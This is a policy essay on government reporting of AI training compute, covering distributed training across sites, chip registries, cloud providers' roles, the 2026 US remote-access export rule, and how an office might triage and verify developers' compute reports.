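The largest public experiment in this group is less convincing. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model of more than 100 billion parameters over a slow network 357 times faster than a conventional method could, with "negligible" harm to the model. According to 0G, a company that promotes the technique, the test lasted only 4,000 steps on a simulated 1 Gbit/s connection, and the model's prediction error was 7.7% higher than with conventional training. That would be a serious loss of quality for a leading developer.

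DiLoCo may work better for larger models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites work in which it improved with model size and sometimes outperformed conventional training. Douillard and colleagues also find that it compares better with conventional training as models grow. But nobody has published a trillion-parameter run that used DiLoCo, so its performance at that size is still a guess.

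The updates may shrink further. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over a 1,000 km fibre link to test how precise the updates must be. On a small task, 5 bits per number were enough, and the link could fail for 2% of exchanges without much harm. Sending 5 bits instead of 16 let the link carry about three times as many updates. Early in training, 1 bit was enough for a 70-million-parameter language model, but the same 1-bit code failed on the small task once training had converged. These are simulations of tiny models, and 4-bit updates were already in use, so the realistic further saving is modest.

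Companies might also use these methods within a single campus, because they reduce the time lost when chips fail. In a conventional run, one failed chip can stop all the others. Douillard and colleagues simulated training on 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Conventional training that could continue with fewer chips after a failure did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for training split across eight loosely connected groups of chips.

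#### What this does to a bandwidth test

A fast network is still good evidence that a set of machines can train a model together, but machines on a slow network may now be able to do so too. For example, two sites with 60,000 H100s each, and a combined capacity of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, could train one model by exchanging updates over a 5 Gbit/s connection. The Commerce test would treat them as two smaller clusters and require no report for either.

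*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a developer could also split a run among several cloud companies to keep each part below a threshold, much as money launderers split large deposits. It considers the trend bad for any rule that depends on seeing large clusters, and suggests that within a decade governments could lose the ability to physically detect leading training runs.

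For now, that seems too pessimistic about the largest developers. Epoch AI expects them to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get enough power, because a split run is harder to manage. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that data centres using several gigawatts are easy to track because of their size. But methods for splitting a run matter more near a threshold, which a company can exceed with only two or three ordinary sites, and as the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls.

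A network test is a poor way to decide which companies owe a report, because it now mainly exempts some of them. Officials could instead add up all the chips a company uses or plans to use on one model, wherever they are. This relies on the company's honesty, so it works better for a reporting duty than for catching someone who is hiding a training run.

### A registry of chips

Developers' reports cannot show officials how many chips everyone else has. The Future of Life Institute proposed to fill this gap with a national registry of large collections of advanced chips, down to the individual GPUs. Chaudhry describes several sources for it:

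- Data centres would report the type, number and total speed of their chips, with regular updates.
- Chip makers would report large purchases and the identity of the buyer.
- Companies with large clusters would report when they sold a significant number of chips.
- AI developers would report which hardware they used for any run above the threshold.

Officials can check developers' reports against chip makers' records. If a developer reports 60,000 H100s and the maker's records show that the data centre bought 100,000, an official can ask about the other 40,000. Resales matter because large companies replace their chips every few years and the old ones remain powerful. Chaudhry proposes that, at a later stage, sellers confirm the chips' locations electronically.

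The networking results point to a weakness in how the proposal defines a large collection. It uses the order's original test, which requires a single data centre and a total of 10^20 operations per second. A company with 400,000 H100s split evenly across eight sites might therefore never appear in the registry. A registry should count chips by owner as well as by site. Even then, it would record only what companies could train, so officials would still need developers' reports to learn what they did train.

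#### Do hardware rules go out of date?

US export controls included a hardware rule that failed quickly. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips partly by the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia designed versions for China with slower links, the A800 and H800, which Export Compliance Daily says were made to comply with the rule. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS believed that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. After one year BIS dropped link speed from the test and added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's speed to its size.

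The cluster test was becoming outdated before Commerce finished it. The network speed it required tripled between the order and the draft, which came less than a year later.

SIIA (2024), a trade association for information companies, asked Commerce to collect only essential data and to work with industry to revise its questions as technology changed. Its examples of questions that would become outdated were about model tests, not hardware. McKernon and colleagues advise against collecting detailed information about hardware because of the security risk, resistance from companies and the lack of a clear benefit to governments. They want the hardware questions to be easy to change, but they would still ask for the number and type of chips and the total speed of the clusters.

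Their distinction is sensible, since a simple inventory goes out of date much more slowly than a technical threshold. If a form has a row for each chip model, with the quantity and number format, a developer can fill it in for a chip that didn't exist when officials wrote the form. The office can update its own table of chip speeds without changing the law. For the network, the developer could state how many chips worked on the model at each site and roughly how often the sites exchanged updates. Officials can interpret those answers whether the link between sites carries 5 Gbit/s or 5,000, and the form doesn't need a new definition of a cluster when a developer changes its training method.

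## Location and provider

The last items on the IAPS list look like the easiest to fill in, since a developer knows whose machines it rented and roughly where they are. But an official who wants to know where a model is, or whose law applies to it, could mean any of these places:

- the site of the chips
- the provider's legal home, which is the country where the company is registered
- the developer's legal home
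- the place where the developer keeps the finished model

For the Iowa run, the answer is probably the United States each time. The differences matter when developers rent chips abroad.

### A case in which all four differ

Suppose a Japanese developer rents 20,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre. The provider is a Singaporean subsidiary of a US cloud company. When training ends, the developer moves the model to rented servers in Ireland because it plans to sell to European customers.

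| Fact | In this case | Who could act on it | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site of the chips | Malaysia | Malaysian authorities | Inspect the building or order the operator to shut the chips down |
| Provider's legal home | Singapore, with a US parent | Singapore, and the US through the parent | Demand records or order the provider to drop the customer |
| Developer's legal home | Japan | Japanese authorities | Question staff, demand test results or fine the company |
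| Where the model is stored | Ireland | Irish courts and police | Order the host to preserve or block that copy |

The US government can't send an inspector to any of these places, but it can put pressure on the American parent. The parent probably has access to its subsidiary's records, though Singapore law might limit what it can hand over. The government also has some control over the chips, because US export rules still apply after a chip leaves the country.

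The storage location is the easiest of the four facts to change. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up two terabytes, which a 10 Gbit/s connection can transfer in 27 minutes. A developer could therefore move a model out of Ireland before an Irish court issued an order. Storing a model in Ireland also does not bring it under the EU's AI Act, because the Act's coverage depends mainly on whether the developer offers the model in the EU.

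"Provider" is ambiguous too. In guidance on an export rule that it later withdrew, BIS recognised that one company may own a data centre, another may guard it, a third may own the chips and a fourth may control access to them over the network. It is most useful for an alarm office to know which company can cut off the customer. If the developer buys through a reseller, the report should name the reseller too.

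### What the provider's name gives an office

The provider's name and an emergency contact let an official reach someone who has the customer's contract, invoices and usage logs. That person may also be able to secure the model or stop the work.

What the provider can do depends on when the official calls. Before training starts, it can refuse to rent out the chips. During training, it can pause the run, restrict access, and preserve the copies of the model that the developer saves at regular intervals. After training, it may have only records. If the Japanese developer discovers a dangerous ability a month after moving its model to Ireland, the Singapore company can't shut the model down.

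The IAPS list includes only the compute provider, which is enough for a notice before training. A report of a dangerous capability should also name the company that currently hosts the model, because officials might otherwise spend the first hours contacting the wrong company.

### What providers can see

Heim and colleagues make the case for using providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They compare them to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them, and to banks, which keep records and look for illegal payments. They give compute providers four jobs:

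- **Security.** Providers protect their data centres and help prevent the theft of model weights.
- **Record-keeping.** They record which customers used how much computing.
- **Verification.** They check customers' identities and some basic facts about their work.
- **Enforcement.** They restrict customers who break the rules, or disable a system that is behaving dangerously, such as one that spreads between computers like a worm.

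Verification requires the provider to know something about what a customer is doing. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can use non-confidential data, most of which they already hold, to determine the type of workload (for example, training a large model or serving users) and how much compute it consumed. The amount of compute is easier to work out because the provider already bills for it.

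The provider can look for patterns in chip use to identify the type of workload. A conventional training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, and they all exchange updates at regular intervals, about every 14 seconds in the Iowa example. Serving users takes smaller groups of chips that need little communication with each other, and the load rises and falls with the time of day. A provider could see these differences without reading the customer's code or data.

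Newer training methods make the patterns less clear. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which resembles serving users. Methods such as DiLoCo exchange updates between sites far less often. A developer could also try to disguise a run by adding artificial pauses or traffic, though this would slow it somewhat. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. A provider's classification is therefore a decent reason to question the customer, but weak evidence that no training took place.

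Providers also can't yet see what matters most to an alarm office. They can confirm that a customer probably trained a large model, and roughly when, but not whether the model can design a pathogen. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can't check which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope that "confidential computing", which hides a customer's data even from the owner of the machine, will eventually help. With more research, it might let customers prove specific facts about a calculation without revealing the rest.

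#### When the developer owns the data centre

Checking a developer's report against its provider's records works best if the two are separate companies with different interests, but often they aren't. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so if Meta filled in the form for a model like Llama, it might name itself as the provider. An official would then have no outside company to call, and both sets of records would come from Meta.

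Heim and colleagues count these in-house operations as compute providers, and say an AI company shouldn't escape the rules by labelling its use as internal. That closes a legal loophole and could oblige Meta's data-centre staff to keep proper logs, but the logs still wouldn't be independent of the company. For an in-house run, officials would need outside evidence, such as the chip makers' sales records that Chaudhry wants in a registry.

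Close partnerships are an intermediate case. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also rent it chips, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. Such a provider has its own records and staff, who could face penalties for falsifying them. But cutting off the developer would reduce both the provider's rental income and the value of its investment, so it is probably more reliable as a source of records than as an enforcer acting on its own initiative.

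### The customer-identification proposal

President Biden's 2023 order would have made US cloud companies report on foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, collecting details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. Providers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

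This rule would have covered a Chinese or French company that rented the Iowa cluster, but not an American one. Heim and colleagues recommended extending it to domestic customers that use enough compute to train the most advanced models. Without that extension, providers would not report to the government on most of the leading US developers.

Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the main basis for the reports on training. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers. The revocation did not by itself end that part of the rule, but Commerce does not seem to have completed it.

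### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US has since dealt with providers through export controls. This took some legal effort because for years the government did not treat renting out a computer as an export. BIS took that position in a 2009 opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. So a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could often rent one in another country.

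In May 2025 BIS (2025) warned that some of these arrangements might need a licence if the chips were used to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. But this applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This test was difficult to apply because data-centre operators seldom know what their customers' models are for.

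Senator McCormick's office (2025) argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access to chips. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to provide that authority (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). BIS then used its existing powers to regulate the chips in overseas data centres rather than their rental.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a company to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has knowledge that they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or an embargoed country such as China. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products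 in online shops, are exempt.

Under the official text, the restriction depends on where the customer has its headquarters, wherever the data centre is. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mistakenly reported that it covered data centres in embargoed countries. The mistake is easy to make because another part of the same rule does depend on the data centre's location. That part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them.

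#### How much computing is significant

The threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier export rules used this kind of score for single chips, and here it is added up across all the chips. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 H100s, or about 280 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, which fit into four racks.

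A cluster of 750 H100s is very small by the standards of the other rules. The cluster trigger in the 2024 Commerce draft was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26.

Like the old cluster test, the score does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s without crossing the threshold and perform almost 9 × 10^24 operations in a year. It might also rent from several providers. The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Two unconnected providers would probably not count as linked, even if a customer used both for one model.

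#### What a provider has to know and record

The provider needs to know who its customer is, who ultimately owns the customer, and how much computing power the customer can use, but it no longer has to guess the purpose of a model. BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership. A company can't avoid this duty by choosing not to check, because under export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. BIS had already warned companies against "self-blinding" in 2025.

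This due diligence will produce records, and export regulations generally require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years. But it won't produce compute reports. The rule's summary mentions a reporting duty only for one exemption, which lets companies with US headquarters receive chips in the five higher-risk countries without a licence. The government otherwise learns about a customer mainly when a provider or exporter applies for a licence. For some chip exports, for example, an earlier BIS rule from January 2026 requires applicants to list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

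From this information, officials could learn that a Chinese-owned company has access to 5,000 H100s in Thailand and estimate what it might train in six months. The information doesn't show how many operations a customer performed or what it trained.

The rule also covers changes after the original sale. Suppose a Chinese group buys the Japanese developer in the earlier example. The chips are still in Malaysia, the provider is still a Singapore company and the developer keeps its Tokyo address. But the data centre now supplies 20,000 H100s to a company with a Chinese parent, so it would probably need a licence to continue. Operators that had such customers before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

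In this example, the deciding fact is who ultimately owns the developer, which the location of the compute alone would not reveal. A report to a US office should therefore name the ultimate parent of both the developer and the provider. Each name takes one line, and companies already have to identify these parents to comply with export law.

The rule also leaves out some of what the 2024 proposal would have covered. It deals with overseas data centres, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Iowa. The proposal would have made providers verify such a customer's identity.

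### Whether a list of sites helps attackers

Reporting exact sites is risky because a government file that shows where companies train their most advanced models would interest saboteurs who want to stop a run and spies who want to steal a model. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers and operators, describes US data centres as unusually attractive targets for foreign adversaries because they concentrate sensitive data, contain export-controlled chips and depend on control systems that an intruder could manipulate. According to US agencies cited in the guide, state-sponsored hackers are already establishing themselves on critical infrastructure networks to prepare for future attacks.

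The locations of the largest sites, though, are seldom secret. A new data centre usually needs planning permission and a large electricity connection, and local newspapers report on both. Companies also announce their sites to attract customers and investors, as Microsoft did with its linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Satellite images show the buildings and cooling equipment, and Epoch AI uses these images along with permits to track construction. A foreign intelligence service would therefore learn little from a list containing only the sites' addresses.

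Smaller sites are harder to find. A run of 10^25 operations takes 10,000 H100s about a month. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the chips draw about 14 megawatts, so they can fit into part of an ordinary commercial data centre with many other tenants. If governments lower their reporting thresholds to 10^25, they will collect more addresses that outsiders don't know.

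A compute report links a place to a particular model, which satellite images don't, even for a famous site. It might show that a company is training its next model at a well-known data centre until 10 December, or that the servers there hold a model with a dangerous ability. Few people know such things, and a saboteur could use them to choose which building to attack and when. The report is therefore more sensitive than any of the public records, even if every address in it is public.

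A provider's name is more useful than a street address to a spy who works over the internet, because it narrows down whose employees and login systems to attack. Omitting street addresses from the reports would not reduce that risk. But officials need the provider's name in an emergency, and many cloud partnerships are public, so limiting who can read the reports is better protection than leaving the name out.

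#### Coarser answers

A form could ask for something less precise than an address.

| What the developer reports | What officials can do with it | What someone who steals the report learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | Work out which governments have authority | Very little |
| Region, such as a US state | Also find the right local authorities and estimate the effect on the electricity grid | A short list of possible sites |
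| Country or region, with the exact site on request | Also inspect a site or compare it with chip sales records, after a delay | No address, unless officials have asked for it |
| Exact site in every report | The same, without the delay | Which model is in which building |

An alarm office rarely needs the data center's address immediately. It needs only the country to contact foreign authorities. Officials can ask the provider to stop a run, and its engineers can cut off access remotely without disclosing which building the chips are in. A developer that rents its chips may not know the address, since cloud companies commonly sell computing by region.

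Inspectors need the address, and if they have to request it first, a dishonest developer could use the delay to delete logs or move a model. The office should therefore be able to ask the provider without warning the developer, and the provider should have to answer within a day. This works poorly when the developer is its own provider, so the case for collecting addresses in advance is stronger for those companies. Their large campuses are also the hardest sites to hide.

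For most reports, the country, the state for US sites, and the provider's emergency contact would be enough. If a run uses several sites, the developer can label them "Site 1" and "Site 2" and give the number of chips at each, and the provider can supply the addresses when an official asks. An agency that protects data centres from physical attack needs the full list of addresses, but it can get that from the owners, and the list doesn't have to include which models are at each site.

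## How an office would use and check a report

The following report is invented. A coordinating office receives it on a Monday in October from a developer whose new model can attack water utilities. In the developer's tests, the model broke into simulated control systems in 6 of 20 attempts without human help, using software flaws that nobody had reported before. Training ended in September, nobody outside the company has access to the model, and the developer knows of no theft or misuse. The compute report reads:

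- amount of compute: 2 × 10^26 operations
- training time: 60 days
- chips: 50,000, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s
- networking: one high-speed network
- location and provider: Ohio, in a cloud company's data centre

The office can send the test results to CISA within the hour. Meanwhile, someone should check whether the compute figures fit together.

### Why the figures need a question

Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds. At full speed for the whole period, the chips could have performed

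50,000 × 10^15 × 5.2 million = 2.6 × 10^26 operations

The developer reports 2 × 10^26, which implies 77% utilisation, well above the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give as the usual range for language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40%, though utilisation tends to fall in bigger runs. Some developers get much less. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running on Nvidia B300 chips, or 18% including the slow warm-up after each restart.

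One possible innocent explanation is that the developer listed the chip's 16-bit speed but trained with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. The chips could then have performed 5.2 × 10^26 operations, and utilisation would be an ordinary 39%. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that a similar mismatch, measuring 4-bit training against a 16-bit peak, can even push utilisation above 100%.

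The office shouldn't assume that this is what happened, because several other explanations fit the same figures.

| Possible explanation | What would then be true | What to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer trained with 8-bit numbers | The compute figure is right and utilisation was 39% | The number format at each stage |
| It left out a second cluster | About 46,000 more chips took part, if all ran at 40% | The chips at each site |
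| The 60 days cover only part of the training | Training took about 116 days at 40% | Dates for each stage |
| The total includes an older model that the developer built on | These chips did only part of the work | Separate figures for each model and stage |
| The total includes repeated calculations | The usual count might be about 1.3 × 10^26 | Whether the count includes repeats |
| The developer calculated with an advertised speed that assumes sparsity | The true total is about 10^26 | The calculation itself |

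Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. Developers usually leave this extra work out of their compute figures, but it can be large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that a company declares as 10^25 operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

The answer matters most if it changes the total. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a total that is twice too high would make the forecast of when others could train a similar model off by almost five months. The office can easily avoid that error by sending an email.

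In this example, the developer replies that it used 8-bit numbers for nearly the whole run and sends a summary of its logs. That explains the inconsistency but doesn't prove the figures are true. A dishonest developer would pick figures that look normal. If the same chips had run for 60 days at 40% of their 16-bit speed, they would have performed just over 10^26 operations. The developer could claim 20% and report half as many operations, which would be below a 10^26 threshold. The Beam figures show that 20% is believable. The developer could also say that the chips spent some of the time on experiments, which Epoch AI finds keep chips less busy than final training runs do.

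Erben and colleagues suggest a more lenient test for comparing a developer's hardware-based estimate with its model-based one. Because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, they would treat a gap as evidence of a breach only if it is implausibly large, such as more than tenfold. This protects honest developers but is too lenient near a threshold. A developer could report a run of 8 × 10^25 operations as 9 × 10^24, stay within the tenfold margin and avoid the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The office should at least ask the developer about any gap between twofold and tenfold.

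### The scheme for grading urgency

The IAPS researchers would adapt Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method for sorting software flaws, to decide how fast to respond. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created the method with CISA in 2019, and CISA developed its own version in 2020. An older, better-known system scores flaws by severity from 1 to 10. The IAPS researchers prefer SSVC because it leads to a decision instead of a number, and because the older scores often ignore how widely people use the faulty software.

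An analyst answers five questions about a flaw, which CISA (2022) sets out in its guide to the method:

| Question | Possible answers |
| --- | --- |
| Are attackers using it? | No evidence; a public demonstration exists; yes |
| How much control does it give an attacker? | Partial; total |
| Can an attacker automate the attack? | No; yes |
| How much do essential services depend on the software? | Minimal; support; essential |
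| How badly could people suffer? | Minimal; material; irreversible |

The analyst combines the last two answers into a single rating of low, medium or high. It is high if the software is essential or the harm irreversible. A decision tree then leads to one of four outcomes:

- **Track:** no action now, and a repair on the normal schedule.
- **Track\*:** the same schedule, but with closer monitoring.
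- **Attend:** supervisors get involved, and the repair comes sooner than normal.
- **Act:** senior leaders get involved and agree on a response, and the repair comes as soon as possible.

If an office applied the tree unchanged to the invented report, the outcome would be only "Attend", even though the model automates the attack, the attack gains total control, and water supply is essential. The tree reaches "Act" only when attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and here they aren't using the capability. The outcome would still be "Attend" if somebody published a working demonstration.

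This makes sense for CISA, which has thousands of flaws to sort and should start with those that criminals are using, but it doesn't suit an office meant to warn people before anyone uses a capability. The adapted tree needs two questions in place of the first: who can use the capability now, and how soon could others use it? In the invented case, only the developer can use it now, but others may be able to within a year. Given the possible harm, that should be enough for "Act".

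The IAPS researchers propose attributes for the tree, such as potential public impact and ease of exploitation, but leave its design to a standards body. They also want officials to agree roughly on what the answers mean, since one official might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

When evidence is missing, CISA's analysts can't answer "unknown". They choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which CISA says requires reliable historical evidence. There are decades of evidence about software flaws but very little about AI capabilities, so a guess about AI capabilities would be much less reliable. The office should allow "unknown" as an answer and set a date for finding out.

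There is not yet a working example of an office that does this for AI reports. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), explains how developers send the office confidential incident reports and risk summaries. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* California is still deciding how to triage those reports as it puts the law into practice, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

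### From the report to a decision

The test results in a report determine which agency receives it. For a cyber test, staff at the office check that the developer has described the test correctly and forward the report to CISA. Of the compute items, only the location could matter here, because the office might also contact a foreign government if the chips were abroad.

How urgent a report is depends first on what the model can do and who has access to it. The amount of compute matters indirectly, because it helps the office estimate how soon others could catch up. If the developer suspected a theft, the provider's name would also matter, because the cloud company might have to lock down the servers that night. The type of chip and the network would still be irrelevant.

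The office needs the amount of compute and the training dates to pick other comparable models to test, preferably with separate figures for later training. Since this is a hacking capability, though, the office should first test models with unusually good coding scores.

The IAPS researchers also suggest testing models that use similar "post-training enhancements", such as the same kind of fine-tuning. But their form leaves out training and fine-tuning techniques, which makes this difficult. If the developer suspects the ability came from a particular technique, the office will have to ask whether it can tell the government's testers.

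**How soon others could match it.** The water utilities need to be ready by the time attackers can download a similar model, since they then wouldn't have to train one. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that openly downloadable models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. If the developer's model is about level with the best closed models, anyone might be able to download a similar one by April or May. By contrast, a developer with a thousand H100s would need about three years of improvements in training methods before it could train a similar model in a month.

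Epoch AI measured that lag with test scores, so the best estimate here doesn't depend on the developer's compute figure, though the figure can help adjust it. The lag might be longer than usual if the developer had used ten times as much compute as its rivals, or much shorter if it had used a tenth as much. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations isn't unusual enough among leading models to justify either adjustment.

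The office therefore grades the report "Act" on Monday, sends it to CISA, and asks government testers to examine the models with the best coding scores first. By Wednesday, the compute question has been answered, and CISA aims to repair the most exposed water systems by the end of March, just before the earliest date in the forecast.

| Decision | Compute items that could change it | Items that would not |
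| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | Location, if the chips are abroad | All the others |
| Urgency | Amount; provider, if the model is at risk | Chip type, networking |
| Other models to test | Amount, by stage and with dates | Chips, networking, location |
| Time until others match it | Amount, with chip-hours as a cross-check | Networking, location |
| Whether to question the report | Amount, time, chips and number format; networking if there are several sites | Location |

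#### If tests are better evidence

A critic could say that officials shouldn't use compute in triage. Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, which is itself only a rough guide to the danger, and officials no longer need it once a developer has tested the model. The critic would treat a small model that can open a dam's floodgates as more urgent than a huge one that can't hack anything.

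The critic is right about severity and routing. If the developer had left out all the compute items, CISA would have received the same report on the same morning. The office would have had less help choosing other models to test, would not have made a minor adjustment to its forecast, and would have missed the inconsistency that might have exposed a second cluster.

Compute figures are more useful when the tests of a model's dangers are weak. Several experts told the IAPS researchers that existing tests might miss the dangers they worry about, and that a test designed for one company's model can't always be used on another's. Compute is counted in the same unit, operations, at every company. If a developer uses 10^27 operations to train a model and reports that it found nothing alarming, the office has a good reason to ask how thoroughly the developer tested it.

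### Checking a run that the developer declared

Erben and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cheating, reporting too little compute for a run and not reporting the run at all. When a developer reports too little, officials have figures they can compare with other evidence. The simplest check is to compare the hardware-based and model-based estimates. This takes almost no effort, but the developer supplies every number, so it mainly catches mistakes.

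#### Provider records

The office can check the report against invoices from the cloud company in Ohio, which should show about 72 million chip-hours (50,000 chips for 60 days). A match would confirm the chips and the time. It would give only an upper limit on the operations, because invoices don't show how efficiently the customer used the chips or in which number format. The invoices also wouldn't show a second cluster at another company.

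The government may also lack the power to demand the records. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so EU officials would often need help from another country. They suggest a voluntary arrangement in which the developer asks its provider for the records and submits them as proof. This would be an easy way for an honest developer to back up its report, but it wouldn't catch a developer that left out a provider's chips and didn't ask that provider for records.

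#### Audits

An auditor could check the report against evidence from the training run. The most useful evidence would be the utilisation logs, the number formats, the count of training tokens, and the copies of the model that the developer saved during training. The auditor could also repeat a small sample of the logged work to see whether the results match, since a match is hard to fake without doing the calculations.

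Chips in a very large cluster fail so often that Erben and colleagues advise officials to accept averages rather than a log for every chip. They also note that when several jobs share one chip, current tools can't measure how much each job used it. A developer could therefore describe some training as other work. The auditor would need to interview engineers as well as read the logs.

#### Energy use

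At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the Ohio cluster would draw 70 megawatts and use about 100 gigawatt-hours in 60 days. If training had taken 116 days instead, the electricity bill would be nearly twice as large. The bill would therefore help rule out a longer run as the explanation for the 77%, but not a second site, which would have its own meter.

Electricity use is a better check on chip-hours than on operations. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that utilisation should track power only while arithmetic limits the chips' speed. When chips wait for data from memory, they can look busy while making little progress with the training. The paper covers only the case where arithmetic is the limit, which it describes as typical of large training runs. An official who saw the expected 100 gigawatt-hours could be fairly confident that the chips were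 running, but not that they had performed 2 × 10^26 operations rather than half that many.

### Finding a run that nobody declared

If a developer files nothing, officials have no figures to compare. They have to start from who could have trained a large model.

Erben and colleagues propose a map of large clusters and their owners. It would resemble Chaudhry's registry of chips but also draw on company announcements and, as a last resort, satellite images and other intelligence. The list would be short because few companies own enough chips for a very large run. If a company had owned 100,000 H100s for a year, enough to pass 10^26 operations in about a month, an official could ask why it had never reported a run. The company might have a good answer, such as that it used the chips to serve customers. To check that answer, the official would have to request much more information, covering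 all of the company's computing.

Officials could also compare a finished model's test scores with its reported compute. More compute generally means better scores, so a model that scores far higher than its reported compute suggests may have used more. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating such outliers. This check is less reliable than it would have been a few years ago. An official relying on older trends who saw Kaplan's figures for the 2026 Claude models would have suspected Anthropic of hiding compute when it had only become more efficient. An unexpectedly high score is a good reason to question the developer, but weak evidence that the developer lied.

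#### Whistleblowers

An employee may know directly that a run took place. A secret run needs engineers to start it, technicians to keep the machines working and someone to pay for the electricity, and any of them can tell the government things that calculations would not reveal. Erben and colleagues want secure, anonymous channels for staff at both AI developers and cloud companies, with protection from retaliation. The AI Act already applies the EU's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act.

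The IAPS researchers add that the people who answer the calls should understand AI. Staff at a general government hotline might not see why a message about 46,000 missing chips matters. Contractors often run data centres, so they need protection too, but California's legislators removed them from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill.

Without such protections, enforcement depends on luck. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on media reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues are more positive, describing the law as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies say. But they partly agree with ARI,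 because they also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

### Technical verification

Researchers are working on ways to check training runs without trusting anyone's word. The most developed is compute accounting, in which an inspector estimates how much work a data centre's chips could have done or actually did, then compares that with the total for the declared jobs. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of it, there was no room for a large secret run. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a similar approach, which would rule out a forbidden run partly by proving which other runs took place.

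The repeated calculations described earlier make it harder to check a declared total against the work the chips did. If a company declares 10^25 operations and its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, a third of the work looks unexplained. It could be harmless repetition or a secret run half the size of the declared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore distinguishes model operations, which count each necessary calculation once, from hardware operations, which include the repeats. A reporting form should include both counts. This would add only one line to the form, and it would also have answered one of the office's questions about the 77%.

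Inspectors still need trustworthy evidence of what the jobs were. In Shavit's scheme, chips would log their activity, regulators would inspect the logs regularly, and governments would track chip sales so that no large stock of chips escaped inspection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that issues a receipt for each job without revealing the company's code or data. A developer could combine its receipts to prove that it hadn't trained a model above a threshold. Receipts might also prove that the public is using the same model that passed the safety tests, which would probably matter more to an alarm office than the exact amount of compute.

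None of this would help an office that opened tomorrow. Erben and colleagues say the technology for complete monitoring doesn't exist yet and that introducing it would take a worldwide effort by governments, chip makers and cloud companies. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing regime had an independent technical way to confirm that a reported compute figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed all relevant runs.

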